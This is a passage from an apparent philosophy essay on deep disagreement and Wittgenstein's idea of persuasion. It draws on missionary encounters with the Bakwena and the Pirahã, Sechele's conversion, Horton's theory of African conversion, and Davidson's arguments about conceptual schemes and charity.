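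Livingstone answers that he gives medicine to living creatures within his reach and can see its effects, while the clouds are far away and often move in a different direction from the smoke. Here the two men come closest to running out of shared reasons, because his answer is a reason only for someone who already separates the things medicine can act on from the things it cannot. Stanley quotes an 1848 letter in which Livingstone complains that pointing out the difference was little use, because the Bakwena applied medicine to their houses, hoes, gardens and shoes.

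The medical doctor also proposes a trial, asking the rain doctor to wait and see whether God sends rain without medicines. The rain doctor is astonished that anybody would think of "making trial of starvation". His refusal is reasonable, because a man who believes that a treatment keeps his people alive will not stop it to satisfy a sceptic. In the journal version Livingstone proposes less risky tests, such as making rain in the dry season, or on the rain doctor's garden and not on the missionary's, and offers to test his own medicine on any person or animal. The rain doctor refuses these too, which is harder to defend. But the evidence was not favouring Livingstone's beliefs either. He had said that God would send rain, and the rain was going to a neighbouring chief who had no regard for Christianity. Livingstone wondered in his journal whether Satan had power over the winds and clouds,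 an explanation that protects his belief in much the way that blaming bad poison protected the Azande's trust in their oracle.

He admitted that his arguments against the rainmakers had failed: "I never succeeded in convincing a single individual of their fallacy". He thought that arguing mainly gave people the impression that he did not want rain. Many already suspected him of having put a spell on their chief, and a stranger who argues against rainmaking during a drought seems to confirm that suspicion. In the 1848 letter he writes that preaching "has always more effect than argument", and that people give up such practices only when they feel the love of Christ. Like Wittgenstein, he puts reasons first and something else after them.

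### Sechele

Preaching also had little effect, measured by converts. David Livingstone is generally said to have made only one, the chief Sechele, a noted rain doctor who gave up rainmaking. Justin Livingstone (2021), in *Sechele and the Record of Intercultural Encounter*, thinks Sechele was probably a main source for the rain doctor's arguments. He quotes a letter in which David Livingstone says that Sechele could out-argue many of the Europeans who looked down on him.

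SOAS Library's *The Life and Afterlife of David Livingstone* (2014) dates Sechele's first meeting with Livingstone to 1843, when one of Sechele's children needed medical treatment. At Livingstone's first public service, Sechele explained that his people always asked questions about a new subject, and asked whether the missionary's forefathers had known of a future judgement. When Livingstone described the scene from the Book of Revelation, Sechele said that the words made his bones shake, then asked why, if this was true, the white men's forefathers had not sent word to his. Livingstone told him about geographical barriers and the slow spread of knowledge, so Sechele was frightened and given a reasoned answer to his objection in the same conversation. He later learned the alphabet in a day and read the Bible constantly. *Sechele's Baptism*, a column in the Botswana newspaper *The Monitor*,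 suggests that he recognised his own life in the books of Samuel and Kings. His father, a ruler, had been murdered, his people had split, and he was trying to unite them as David had united Israel. This is a modern guess at his feelings, but it fits what he read. No surviving account records an argument that changed his mind about rain, and he often told Livingstone that rainmaking was the hardest thing to give up.

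When Sechele, the Bakwena chief, saw that Livingstone was anxious for his people to believe, he asked whether Livingstone expected to manage it by talking to them. Sechele said he could get them to do things only by thrashing them. He offered to call his headmen and their rhinoceros-hide whips, and said "we will soon make them all believe together." Livingstone says Sechele was surprised that he would use entreaty, since Sechele never asked his subjects' opinion on anything else. The chief then tried setting an example. In the past, he said, when a chief loved hunting, everyone got dogs, but now he loved the word of God and not one of his brothers would join him. Only his family came to his prayer meetings, and they came because he ordered them to.

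Sechele had to send away four of his five wives before Livingstone would baptise him. According to The Monitor, the women of the community stopped tending their gardens in protest, and the men spent a week trying to change his mind. Moshoeshoe, the king of Lesotho, sent him ten cattle and two horses and promised him guns. He advised Sechele to let his people believe what they liked but never to become a believer himself, because a king should not put himself under another's authority. Sechele was still baptised on 1 October 1848. The bribe and the intimidation came from people who opposed his conversion, so he is unlikely to have converted for immediate gain. He did benefit from the connection later, when missionaries helped him publish a complaint in Cape Town and send it to London after Boer settlers attacked his town in 1852.

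Sechele took up Christianity without fully abandoning his old world-picture. Within months he had resumed relations with one of the wives he had sent away, and Livingstone barred him from communion, though Sechele insisted that he would never give up Jesus. By the 1870s he was asking missionaries to pray for rain while also employing rainmakers. In 1883 he defended himself in a missionary magazine for having executed people as witches, saying that many had seen them practise witchcraft. Yet one missionary thought he knew the Bible better than any other African in the region, and he preached to the Ndebele, in what is now Zimbabwe, before European missionaries settled there. The historian Neil Parsons believes that he did more to spread Christianity in nineteenth-century southern Africa than virtually any European missionary.

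The editor of the same magazine wrote that Noah's flood had not covered the whole earth, although Europeans had once taken the story literally. Justin Livingstone describes Sechele's ironic reply, which asked whether his people should now leave the writings of God and take advice from the editor's mouth. Forty years earlier, before his conversion, Sechele had no reason to accept what the Bible said, but now he and the missionaries shared it as an authority, and he could use it to accuse them of inconsistency. Whatever led him to accept it, the two sides then had more reasons in common.

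### A missionary who lost his faith

In Wittgenstein's example, missionaries change the natives' minds. But Daniel Everett, who went to Brazil in 1977 as a missionary to the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who speak only their own language, had become an atheist by the late 1980s. Earlier Protestant missionaries had worked among the Pirahã since 1959 without converting anybody. Everett's organisation did not allow its members to preach, and expected them to translate the New Testament and rely on the text alone to persuade people.

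In *Converting the Missionary*, a chapter of his memoir *Don't Sleep, There Are Snakes*, Everett (2008) describes his failure to convert the Pirahã. He told them how his stepmother's suicide had led him to Jesus, and they burst out laughing, because Pirahã do not kill themselves. They asked whether Jesus was dark like them or light like him. When he admitted that neither he nor anyone he knew had ever seen Jesus, they lost interest. He then recorded the Gospel of Mark with a Pirahã man speaking the lines. A listener recognised the voice and pointed out that this man had never seen Jesus and didn't want him. Everett came to think that the Pirahã accept a report only from someone who witnessed the event or heard of it from a witness.

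He gives several causes for his change of mind. He had since trained as a scientist and would have demanded the same sort of evidence for any other claim. He admired the Pirahã, who seemed happy and did not feel lost, and his teachers had told him that people must feel lost before anyone can save them. Brazilian intellectuals and his own reading had already given him doubts, and he calls the Pirahã "the last straw".

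The Pirahã gave Everett a reason to doubt his faith by his own standards, since he already believed in asking for evidence and had been exempting his religion from it. Their happiness was also evidence against his belief that people without the gospel live in despair, though not against the gospel itself. He did not adopt their standard of relying on living witnesses. In a 2009 speech to an atheist organisation, he talked confidently about ancient Guatemala and the origins of maize, which no living person has witnessed. Nor is their standard simply a scientific one. After Everett showed slides of New Testament scenes, an older man reported that Jesus had come to the village that night and chased the women, and two others confirmed it. Everett's account is retrospective and his theory of Pirahã culture is controversial, but on his telling the case involves far less persuasion than its drama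 suggests. Even so, he hid his loss of faith for years, and he says that it broke up his family.

### Horton's theory of conversion

Everett told the same audience that Livingstone's first step was to destroy the local culture through capitalism, so that people would feel worthless and listen to the missionary. Livingstone's own argument in *Missionary Travels* is milder. He wanted missionaries to promote commerce because it would break down isolation faster than anything else and make African peoples feel that they and others depended on one another. A century later, the anthropologist Robin Horton also saw the end of isolation as the key to conversion, but he gave missionaries a much smaller role.

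Horton (1971), in *African Conversion*, started from John Peel's study of independent churches among the Yoruba of Nigeria. He objected to Peel's treatment of rationality as the mark of a literate elite. In Horton's view, traditional African religion was already a way of explaining, predicting and controlling events. It typically had local spirits, who dealt with everyday life, and a remote supreme being, who had made the world. People in a small, closed community had most use for the spirits. When long-distance trade or work elsewhere drew them into a wider world, the local spirits explained less of what happened to them, and they turned towards the supreme being, who ruled everywhere. Horton thought this would happen even without Islam or Christianity, which acted as little more than catalysts. If he was right, many converts had reasons by the standards they had always used, and conversion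 was much less of a leap than Wittgenstein's remark implies.

Humphrey Fisher, a scholar of Islam in Africa, criticised Horton's theory in 1973, and Horton replied two years later. Horton took seriously the objection that belief in the supreme being varied a good deal even where neither Islam nor Christianity had any influence. Seat's *Christian Confrontations with Indigenous Beliefs in the Niger Delta* (2016) tests the theory on Bonny and Brass, two trading towns on the West African coast. They had traded with Europeans since at least the seventeenth century, and some of their people spoke English, Portuguese and Dutch. By Horton's reasoning the supreme being should have dominated their religion, but missionaries in the 1870s found people praying mostly to local divinities and regarding the supreme being as too high to approach. Seat argues that change came when Christians attacked particular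 beliefs. Giving up these beliefs left a gap that Christianity, among other things, could fill. He concedes that trade might have worked more slowly than Horton supposed.

Seat's evidence weakens the claim that a wider world is enough to bring about conversion, but not Horton's more modest point that converts were trying to explain their experience. Even that point doesn't fully explain individual choices. Sechele's brothers lived in the same widening world, yet for years they would not join him. The rain doctor already prayed to a supreme being and saw no need to change anything else.

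### What "persuasion" covers

Duncan Pritchard says that Wittgenstein's word "persuasion" in section 612 suggests coercion and bribery. The history of missions partly supports this, but missionaries influenced people in too many ways for any one word to describe well. Livingstone argued, preached, ran a school and treated the sick. He gave salt to poor people whose diet of roots had made them ill, a remedy he had learned from the local doctors. He thought that no one could expect healthy feelings in hungry people without "feeding them into them". When he writes that his influence over the Bakwena "depended entirely on persuasion", he means that he had no power to command them. He counts his arguments as persuasion, whereas Wittgenstein uses the word for what happens after arguments end.

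Wittgenstein's German word is *Überredung*, from a verb that means to talk someone round. It covers preaching, entreaty, and telling a frightened chief about the last judgement, whether or not the speaker is honest, but it doesn't cover whipping or feeding people. Pritchard's suspicion therefore fits Wittgenstein's bracketed example better than it fits the word, since anyone who thinks of what happened when missionaries converted people will also think of trade goods and soldiers.

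The Bakwena themselves distinguished between doing and believing. During the drought, old counsellors came to Livingstone in the evenings and begged him to let Sechele make rain just once. They promised that in return everybody would come to school, and sing and pray as long as he pleased. They were offering attendance, which was all that Sechele's whips could have produced, but Livingstone wanted people to believe that Christianity was true.

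Schooling and status are harder to classify. A chief who learns to read so that he can study a book himself gains a means of judging it, and Sechele used his reading to contradict missionaries. But a pupil may also believe a teacher because the teacher has medicine, wagons and guns. Everett noticed this when he showed filmstrips to the Pirahã, who had no tradition of fiction and took the pictures to be real. For all they knew, he says, he could call in a bombing raid. Such a viewer may come to believe something without being threatened or paid, but also without being given anything that bears on whether it is true. Telling the good cases from the bad ones requires a test that neither Wittgenstein nor his missionaries supply.

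### Hitchcock's charge

The Canadian philosopher David Hitchcock thinks the trouble starts earlier, when someone decides that reasons have run out. He was in the audience in 1983 when Fogelin first presented his paper on deep disagreement. Hitchcock then believed that abortion was wrong because an unborn child at some point becomes a person with a right to life. He shared Fogelin's commitment to human rights and knew the facts of embryology, yet he heard Fogelin trace views like his to a religious belief in souls. In *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, Hitchcock (2020) says he resented being told, in effect, that he was not a person to be reasoned with.

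Hitchcock's main argument is that people who disagree can never be sure they have tried everything. They can work out the consequences of each other's commitments, look for a third position, or find common ground elsewhere. Nobody is therefore ever justified in concluding that a disagreement is beyond argument and switching to other means. Doing so dismisses the other person's point of view, and when this happens between colonisers and indigenous people, Hitchcock calls it intellectual colonialism. He would rather ask the oracle's users what limits they put on its authority and what it says about physics, and invite them to put similar questions to him. *Deep Disagreements*, a chapter by Aikin and Talisse, adds that someone who mistakes a hard disagreement for a hopeless one loses the chance to learn from the other side, and that we would object if others used propaganda on us because they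 thought the disagreement was hopeless.

Part of the charge does not apply to Fogelin, since Hitchcock grants in a footnote that Fogelin may not have been recommending persuasion at all. Hitchcock also admits that some people may argue in good faith, with great skill, and never agree. So reasons may run out even if nobody can be certain that they have. Livingstone's case is awkward for Hitchcock because Livingstone did much of what Hitchcock asks and convinced nobody. He lived for six months apart from other Europeans to learn the language, listened to the rain doctors' arguments, wrote them down and told his readers that they were "remarkably acute".

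It can also be more respectful to say that people reason well from different certainties, as Evans-Pritchard said of the Azande, than to insist that they share ours and reason badly. The disrespect comes from going further and treating the other person as someone to work on, no longer as someone who might be right. Livingstone never seriously considered that the rain doctor might be right, but he kept answering him. Everett went further and let the Pirahã's questions count against his own beliefs. A missionary who had decided at the outset that they could not be reasoned with would have had no reason to listen to them.

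## A people whose thought could not be translated

Livingstone wrote down the rain doctor's arguments in English, and his readers could follow them. Outsiders found much about the Azande, the Bakwena and the Pirahã strange, but could say in their own languages what these people believed. A rival way of thinking might conceivably be stranger still. If a people's thought had nothing in common with ours, we would have no reasons to offer them and would have to rely on persuasion alone from the start.

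The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we cannot make sense of a people whose thought could not be translated. He was responding to writers such as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that the Hopi language contained a metaphysics alien to English, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds". They supposed that people organise experience through different systems of categories, or conceptual schemes, and that what counts as real in one scheme may not count as real in another. Davidson noticed that their examples were less extreme than their conclusions, since Whorf explained in English what his Hopi sentences meant, and Kuhn described older science in modern terms.

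### True but untranslatable

Davidson begins by associating schemes with languages. People who speak different languages can share a scheme, provided someone can translate one language into the other. A different scheme would therefore need a language that we could not translate into ours. Nobody can compare schemes by temporarily giving up their own language, because without it they could not think.

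Suppose we could translate nothing these people said. One might reply that they are not speaking, since any evidence that we cannot interpret their noises is also evidence that the noises are not language. Davidson believes this but thinks it needs an argument. He considers a possible counterexample, in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. We would have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and if he told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had translated *him* correctly.

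A relativist therefore needs some other sign that the Plutonians have a language and a scheme. He might say that their language organises reality. But just as organising a closet means arranging the things in it, organising nature requires picking out things in nature, and if the Plutonians pick out the same things we do, we have a basis for translation. He might say instead that their scheme fits the evidence. He must mean all possible evidence, since a false theory can fit the evidence available now. But a theory that fits all possible evidence, Davidson says, is simply a true theory. When someone says "My skin is warm", her statement is true if her skin is warm, and adding that it fits the facts or the course of experience explains nothing further. So the claim that the Plutonians have a different scheme just means that what they say is largely true but we cannot translate it.

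Finally, Davidson denies that we understand "true" apart from translation. He relies on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth for a language. The theory must state, for each sentence, the conditions under which it is true. For German, it must tell us that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the words "snow is white" translate the German sentence. Davidson thinks the test expresses our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. If he is right, we have no clear idea of a language whose sentences are mostly true but which we cannot translate.

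### The ketch and the yawl

We can more easily imagine a people whose language is only partly translatable. Davidson approaches this case through a difficulty in ordinary conversation. We cannot tell what a person means without knowing a good deal about what she believes, and we cannot tell in any detail what she believes without understanding what she says. But we can often tell that she holds a certain sentence true, and her holding it true depends on both what she means by it and what she believes.

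In Davidson's example, you are watching a ketch sail by when your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both are sailing boats with a smaller mast behind the main one, but a ketch's smaller mast stands in front of the rudder post and a yawl's stands behind it. Your companion may mean by "yawl" what you mean and have a false belief about this boat. Or she may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches, and be right about the boat. Her remark fits both explanations, but Davidson finds the second more plausible if she has good eyesight and a clear view.

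You could ask her where the smaller mast stands. If she says it is behind the rudder post, she has misjudged the boat, and if she says it is in front, she uses the word differently. But her answer helps only if she means what you mean by "mast", "behind" and "rudder". You could check those words too, each time relying on others. If you supposed she might be wrong about everything, or might mean something unusual by every word, you could not work out what she believes or what she means.

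For this reason, Davidson says, "if we want to understand others, we must count them right in most matters." Philosophers call this the principle of charity, but Davidson does not think of it as generosity. Until an interpreter has matched the speaker's sentences with her own, she cannot find the speaker mistaken about anything. She has to begin by assuming that people usually hold a sentence true when she thinks it is true, and then allow for errors she can explain. Charity leaves room for disagreement, but disagreement depends on agreement about other things, since your companion can be wrong about the boat only if the two of you agree about masts and rudders.

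Davidson also concludes that when others think differently from us, we may describe the difference as one of concepts or of belief, and no general principle or evidence can force the choice. This weakens the contrast that Godden and Brenner borrowed from Hacker, between two people who misread a ruler and two people who have not yet agreed on a ruler, because we could often describe the same dispute either way. Wittgenstein allowed for something similar when he wrote that there is no sharp division between the moving water and the shifting riverbed. Conversion to a new world-picture may then differ only in degree from an ordinary change of mind.

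### What a rival must share with us

Some of Wittgenstein's remarks in *On Certainty* come close to the principle of charity. He writes that the truth of a person's statements is the test of whether that person understands them (§80), so certain false statements make the understanding uncertain (§81). He also says that a man must already judge in conformity with mankind before he can make a mistake (§156). He then asks whether we would understand someone who could not remember whether he had always had five fingers, or two hands.

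Wittgenstein differs from Davidson over which agreements matter. Davidson asks for agreement on most matters, whatever they are, while Wittgenstein says that particular falsehoods make us doubt that someone understands his own words. A man could be wrong about a hundred battles without our wondering whether he knew what "battle" meant, but we would doubt that he understood his words if he told us that he had never had a body. Wittgenstein also says that if Moore denied the things he calls certain, we would regard him as demented, a response that Davidson's example does not suggest.

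Kusch explains why we would sooner question a man's meaning or competence than accept that he really disagrees with us about whether we have hands. We have far more evidence that we have hands than that he means what we mean, or is as good a judge of the matter as we are. If we treated his remark as an ordinary difference of opinion, we would be trusting the weaker evidence over the stronger.

Even in a deep disagreement, then, any rival we can understand shares many beliefs with us. An outsider who says that the Azande oracle gave a false answer about Ndoruma must assume that the Azande are right about fowls, huts and who Ndoruma is. But the shared beliefs may have no bearing on the dispute, and both parties may be wrong about it. Davidson declines to conclude that all people share one conceptual scheme. He writes that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot intelligibly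 say that they are one either.

### Objections to Davidson

The argument about truth is less secure than the argument about charity. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that there may be truths beyond the reach of some minds, and imagined people who never develop mentally past the age of nine. They could not translate Maxwell's equations into anything they say, but the equations would be no less true, and he asked why we should not stand in the same relation to some higher beings. A defender of Davidson can answer that the nine-year-olds would understand much of what adults said about food, weather and getting dressed, so translation would fail only in part. This answers Nagel's example, but it does not show that there could not be beings with whom translation failed totally. Davidson's own conclusion is that we could never be in a position to *judge* that others had concepts or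 beliefs radically different from ours. We can leave open whether such beings could exist without our being able to tell, because if we could not recognise that they were speaking, we would have no disagreement with them to settle by reasons or persuasion.

A person can also understand a language without being able to translate it into their own. Kuhn made this point in reply to critics, noting that a historian can learn the vocabulary of an old science as a child learns its first language, even where no modern words match it. Davidson's defenders can grant this. A historian who has learned the old vocabulary can usually explain in English, at some length, how the words worked, and she could not have learned it without assuming its speakers were right about most of what they saw in front of them. We should therefore claim only that a rival must be *intelligible* to us, not that we must be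 able to translate everything he says. The weaker claim is enough to support the conclusion about shared beliefs.

Other critics think that Davidson has not ruled out conceptual schemes. His main target is the dualism between raw experience or reality and a scheme that organises it. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, contends that Davidson's own work illustrates a way to hold this dualism. Even if Davidson does refute it, an epistemic relativist may not need it. A relativist about the two courts, one of which convicts on the word of an oracle, has no reason to suppose that they impose different categories on raw experience. He can grant that the judges understand each other perfectly and agree on who the prisoner is and what the charge is. He claims only that they follow different standards of proof and that there is no neutral way to rank those standards.

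### From shared beliefs to a settled dispute

Some philosophers think shared certainties do more than let people understand each other. Pritchard, for instance, holds in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement* (2021) that people's hinge commitments differ only superficially, which leaves room to resolve even deep disagreements rationally. Religious disputes give a reason to doubt this. A Catholic and an atheist can agree that 2 + 2 = 4, that the earth exists and that they have hands, without agreeing on anything that would settle whether there will be a Last Judgement. Kusch holds that some of the evidence for a religious outlook is available only to people who have already adopted it.

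Sums and hands are easy examples, however. Charity requires people to agree on much more, and some of that agreement may be relevant to their disputes. Everett and the Pirahã agreed that one should ask how a speaker knows what he reports, and this helped Everett lose his faith. A better test is a dispute whose parties share beliefs about its subject.

Kusch describes one such case from the eighteenth century. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier held that all substances are elements or compounds of elements, and that all of them have weight. Joseph Priestley explained chemical change by weightless principles, such as phlogiston, which act on passive substances. The two men took each other seriously, learned from each other and used each other's data. But they had no shared way of turning the data into evidence, since each relied on his own view of what substances are to decide what an experiment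 supported. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang, whom Kusch follows, thinks both men disclosed all their data and each was entitled to hold his view, though historians dispute the first point. The case shows how much two people can share while still disagreeing about what it proves. It does not show that shared data can never lead to a settlement, since chemists eventually gave up phlogiston.

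Reinterpreting a rival's words may not remove the difference either. Wittgenstein imagined people who sell wood by the area a pile covers, whatever its height. If rearranging a pile does not convince them that it contains as much wood as before, he thought, we should presumably conclude that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood". As in the ketch and yawl example, reinterpreting their words lets us avoid attributing a foolish belief to them, here about quantities. But they still charge more for the same logs when someone spreads them out. Kusch, who finds a principle of charity in Wittgenstein's treatment of them, concludes that their practice may be right in their setting and ours in ours, with no higher authority to decide between them. Kusch's use of charity leads him to a form of cultural relativism, while Davidson used it against relativism about concepts. Both uses are possible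 because charity makes people's words and beliefs intelligible without determining which of two intelligible practices to follow.

Whether shared beliefs are enough to settle a dispute therefore depends on the dispute. Gariazzo makes a similar objection in *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism*, arguing that Pritchard's examples of deep disagreements can be resolved rationally because of particular features that not every deep disagreement has.

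### Whether a deep disagreement is a disagreement

Davidson's argument casts doubt on the idea of deep disagreement. Two people with no common ground do not share enough meanings to contradict each other, so they are not disagreeing. If they do have common ground, they can argue from it, so their disagreement does not seem deep. *Deep Disagreements* offers optimists the first half of this dilemma. They could concede that argument would be impossible without any shared background, but add that no actual dispute is like that.

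Thomas (2022), in *What's So Deep about Deep Disagreement?*, a master's thesis at Central European University, argues that understanding a claim partly means understanding what would count for or against it. He imagines a community that treats the usefulness of a belief as a reason to think it true. Its members seem incoherent until we learn that, according to them, their gods make useful beliefs true. We then understand them only because we can see why usefulness would be a reason, and we dispute the claim about the gods. Similarly, a believer and an unbeliever can agree that an infallible book would be an excellent source on the age of the earth, but disagree about whether this book is infallible. If two people agree on what would count as a reason but have none to offer that the other accepts, they are in a situation that is also common in mundane disputes. Thomas concludes that philosophers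 should stop using "deep disagreement" as a technical term.

The second half of this argument is less convincing than the first. Fogelin's baseball fans may also have no evidence to show each other at the moment, but they know where to find it and would accept what they found. The rain doctor and Livingstone knew of no such source of evidence, and each proposed tests or offered testimony that the other had grounds for refusing. A disagreement can be deep in this sense even if the parties agree on nearly everything else, because they don't agree on how to settle the question at issue.

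Defenders of the idea often treat depth as a matter of degree. Campolo says that deep disagreement concerns how far people share an understanding, and that argument cannot resolve some disagreements. Phillips points out that Fogelin thought people in a deep disagreement could go on giving reasons, but that it would be futile. Both accounts allow the parties to share something. Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, requires any theory to treat the parties as really disagreeing, and he refuses to define such disagreements as rationally irresolvable. His example is a creationist who thinks the earth is no more than 6,000 years old and a neighbour who thinks it is much older. They mean the same planet and roughly the same thing by a year, so at least one of them must be wrong. This answers the first half of the dilemma for disputes about facts like the age of the earth, whatever we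 say about the standards behind them.

Disagreement over standards is harder to explain. *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that if certainties are neither true nor false, as Moyal-Sharrock thinks, disagreement over them begins to look impossible. Coliva and Palmira, in *Disagreement Unhinged, Constitutivism-Style*, answer that people can disagree over a certainty by disagreeing over a concept. In their example, a sceptic and a philosopher who accepts hinge certainties disagree about how to explain what epistemic rationality is. This answer fits philosophers, who do argue about the concept of rationality, better than it fits the Bakwena, who were arguing about rain. The Bakwena's dispute is more like the one between the two courts, since a community must either use the medicines or stop using them.

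In *Shared Grounds, Shifting Agreements*, Pérez Chico (2025) accepts that people in deep disagreement have common ground and concludes that "no disagreement is ever truly as deep as the term suggests". He calls such disagreements liminal, a word anthropologists use for the stage of a rite of passage when a person has left one status but not yet entered the next. He thinks agreements are liminal too, because people renegotiate treaties and scientists revise accepted theories. Fogelin traced deep disagreements to a clash between forms of life, but Pérez Chico replies that these all belong to one human form of life, which allows people to make sense of even very foreign customs. Whether they then agree depends largely on their willingness to acknowledge each other.

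Pérez Chico is right that common humanity makes understanding possible, though he also quotes Wittgenstein's remark that a traveller may master a country's language and still not understand its people. His step from understanding to agreement is weaker. Being willing to agree gives two people no reason to choose one view over the other. Livingstone never considered that the rain doctor might be right, but we cannot infer from this who would have won the argument if he had. Fogelin never denied that people in a deep disagreement might come to agree, only that rational procedures could bring them to it. Pérez Chico says that understanding does not depend on rational factors alone, so he gives Fogelin little reason to change his mind.

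## A king taught that the world began with him

Wittgenstein also imagined a disagreement in which the two sides would easily understand each other. In section 92 of *On Certainty*, he asks whether a man could have good reasons for believing that the earth has existed only since his own birth, if people had always told him so. Men have believed that they could make rain, Wittgenstein writes, so why should a king not grow up believing that the world began with him? He then imagines this king meeting Moore, who claimed to know that the earth had existed long before he was born, and asks whether Moore could really prove his own belief right.

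Moore's position is weaker than it first appears. In the next section, Wittgenstein asks what could lead him to believe the opposite of what Moore says he knows, and he can think only of a memory or of having been told. Nobody remembers the time before his own birth, so Moore and the king both began with what other people told them about it. Moore can add that historians and geologists agree with him, but the king has no reason yet to trust them about a time he thinks never happened.

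Wittgenstein says that Moore might convert the king, but that it would be "a conversion of a special kind", in which the king comes to look at the world in a different way. If Moore told him that a battle took place in spring and not in autumn, the king could change that one belief and keep the rest. But if he comes to believe that the earth is old, he will also believe that his mother had a childhood, that people built the ruins on his land before he was born, and that he is one of a long line of kings. He can also start to treat old documents as evidence about the time before him.

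Wittgenstein introduces the word "persuasion" in section 262, where he describes another man, who grew up in quite special circumstances and was taught that the earth came into being fifty years ago. Wittgenstein says that we might instruct him that the earth has long existed. This would mean passing our whole world-picture on to him, which Wittgenstein calls "a kind of persuasion". Hacker, in his edition of Wittgenstein, dates both remarks to 1950. In the later remark about missionaries, persuasion begins where reasons end, but here it could look like an ordinary lesson.

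He explains in section 233 why it would not be one. If a child asked him whether the earth existed before the child was born, he would answer that it had existed long before, and would feel that he was saying something funny. It would be as if the child had asked whether a certain mountain was higher than a tall house. The answer is easy, but a child who asks this does not yet understand how big mountains are, and hearing "yes" will not teach him. He has to learn many other things, and what he learns first is a whole system of beliefs, in which "Light dawns gradually". The man of section 262 has to do the same as an adult who already has another system of beliefs.

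### Simplicity and symmetry

Wittgenstein ends section 92 with a reminder that people are sometimes convinced of a view by its simplicity or symmetry, and then say something like "That's how it must be." He does not apply this to the king, but it is easy to do so. Suppose the king has a younger brother. Moore's account treats both births as events in a world that already existed, while the king's account makes his own birth unlike every other. The king's account also makes exceptions of many other things. For example, it implies that every grown tree in the kingdom grew from a seed, except those that were already tall when he was born.

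Simplicity and symmetry might be values that hold across world-pictures. If so, Moore can appeal to something the king already respects, and the king's conversion has a rational basis even though Moore proves nothing. The king may well respect simplicity, since a sensible king would suspect theft if his treasurer offered a separate excuse for each missing coin.

People can judge simplicity in different ways. Moore's account has fewer exceptions, but the king's has a much shorter past with far fewer people and events, and he might think that simpler. If they both value simplicity, Moore can start by appealing to it, but this might not persuade the king, who may still have to learn to care more about exceptions than about length when the subject is the past.

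In the general account of certainties that opens *Analysing holocaust survivor testimony*, Kusch reads the passage differently. He reports that Anscombe thought the king was best understood as a religious leader such as the Dalai Lama, because the passage mentions rainmaking. Kusch notes that Wittgenstein says of some other people that they are wrong and we know it, but never says this of the king. He connects the king with section 238, where Wittgenstein imagines questioning someone who says that the earth did not exist before his birth, to find out which of Wittgenstein's convictions the man rejects. If the man turned out to contradict his fundamental attitudes, Wittgenstein writes, "I should have to put up with it." Kusch takes this to mean that we cannot properly apply our terms of appraisal to the man's outlook, and makes it an example of his relativism of distance. On this reading,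 simplicity persuades some people and not others, and neither group has made a mistake.

However, we can put up with a belief and still think it wrong, as we might with a neighbour's belief in astrology. Section 238 shows that Wittgenstein expected some of these conversations to fail, but not that he had no opinion about who was right. He did not treat rainmaking as beyond criticism either, since in section 132 he writes that "we say this contradicts all experience", though he then compares the belief in it with our own belief that aeroplanes and radio spread culture. Section 236 supports Kusch's reading better. There Wittgenstein asks whether a man who says that the earth has not existed for long must be contradicting science or history at all, and whether his belief might instead be "a mystical one". Whether the king's belief is mystical depends on what he does with it, so Moore would have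 to find out. The comparison with the Dalai Lama helps even less with the man in section 262, about whom Wittgenstein says nothing religious.

### Training, reasons and persuasion

*Communication and Conversion in Wittgenstein's 'On Certainty'*, Buckhalter's (2013) doctoral thesis at Durham University, describes the persuasion and conversion in these notes as non-rational. Godden and Brenner disagree, and their case depends on the order in which people learn. Training comes first. A child learns to count, name colours and fetch the red book by copying adults and being corrected by them. They cannot give him reasons for any of this, because he does not yet know what a reason is. Once he has learned enough, he can give and understand reasons, which means applying concepts he already shares with others. Persuasion in Wittgenstein's sense comes later still. It gives somebody who already knows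 how to reason a new concept, or extends an old one.

Godden and Brenner call this persuasion "rhetoric in the service of concept-formation", with no suggestion of trickery. It prepares a person to use a concept, as training does, so the persuader cannot assume that he already uses the concept correctly. Unlike training, it can involve reasoning. The persuader cannot prove his point from shared principles or generalise from agreed data, but he can reason by analogy, and the hearer can answer with analogies of his own.

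Godden and Brenner's best example is a story the philosopher John Wisdom told about his childhood. He thought 3 × 0 should equal 3, because multiplying by zero seemed to mean not multiplying at all, which should leave the three unchanged. His tutor pointed out that 3 × 3 is three threes, 3 × 2 is two threes and 3 × 1 is one three, so 3 × 0 should be no threes. Godden and Brenner grant that the boy's argument was not a bad one. He gave it up because the tutor showed him how 3 × 0 = 0 fitted into the arithmetic he was learning, not because the tutor had authority over him.

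The tutor could have gone further. The boy presumably accepted that 3 × (2 + 1) equals 3 × 2 plus 3 × 1. By the same rule, 3 × (1 + 0) equals 3 × 1 plus 3 × 0, which on his view comes to 6. But 3 × (1 + 0) is 3 × 1, which is 3. To keep his answer, he would have to give up the rule whenever a zero appeared. If he already believed the rule had no exceptions, he was being inconsistent, and this argument would give him a reason in the ordinary sense to change his answer. If he had used the rule only with other numbers, accepting that it has no exceptions would be part of what he was learning.

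Godden and Brenner think that adults face similar choices. If a square's sides are one unit long, no fraction gives the exact length of its diagonal. They imagine the followers of Pythagoras, who knew only whole numbers and fractions, arguing over whether to count such a length as a number. Each side could point out similarities and differences between this length and the numbers they already had, and weigh these against what people use numbers for. Refusing to count it as a number would not have been an error in calculation.

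In the same way, they suggest, we might convince the man of section 262 that our picture is simpler or more symmetrical than his. He would learn to apply concepts in a way he was not at first inclined to, and then recognise that this suited his own projects and allowed him to go on. His reasons would concern the picture as a whole rather than an isolated mistake.

### Campolo's warning

Godden and Brenner largely accept Campolo's account of how people reason together. Campolo warns against relying on reasons where people lack a shared practice, and Godden (2013) describes this warning and responds to it in *Commentary on* Chris Campolo's "Argumentative virtues and deep disagreement". Campolo thinks people reason together to repair an interruption in a shared activity. Two carpenters who disagree about a joint each offer a reason or two and then get back to work. Their reasons come from their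 understanding of what they are both doing. Two people who lack such an understanding can still produce sentences that look like reasons, but Campolo says that they "might as well consult a Ouija board".

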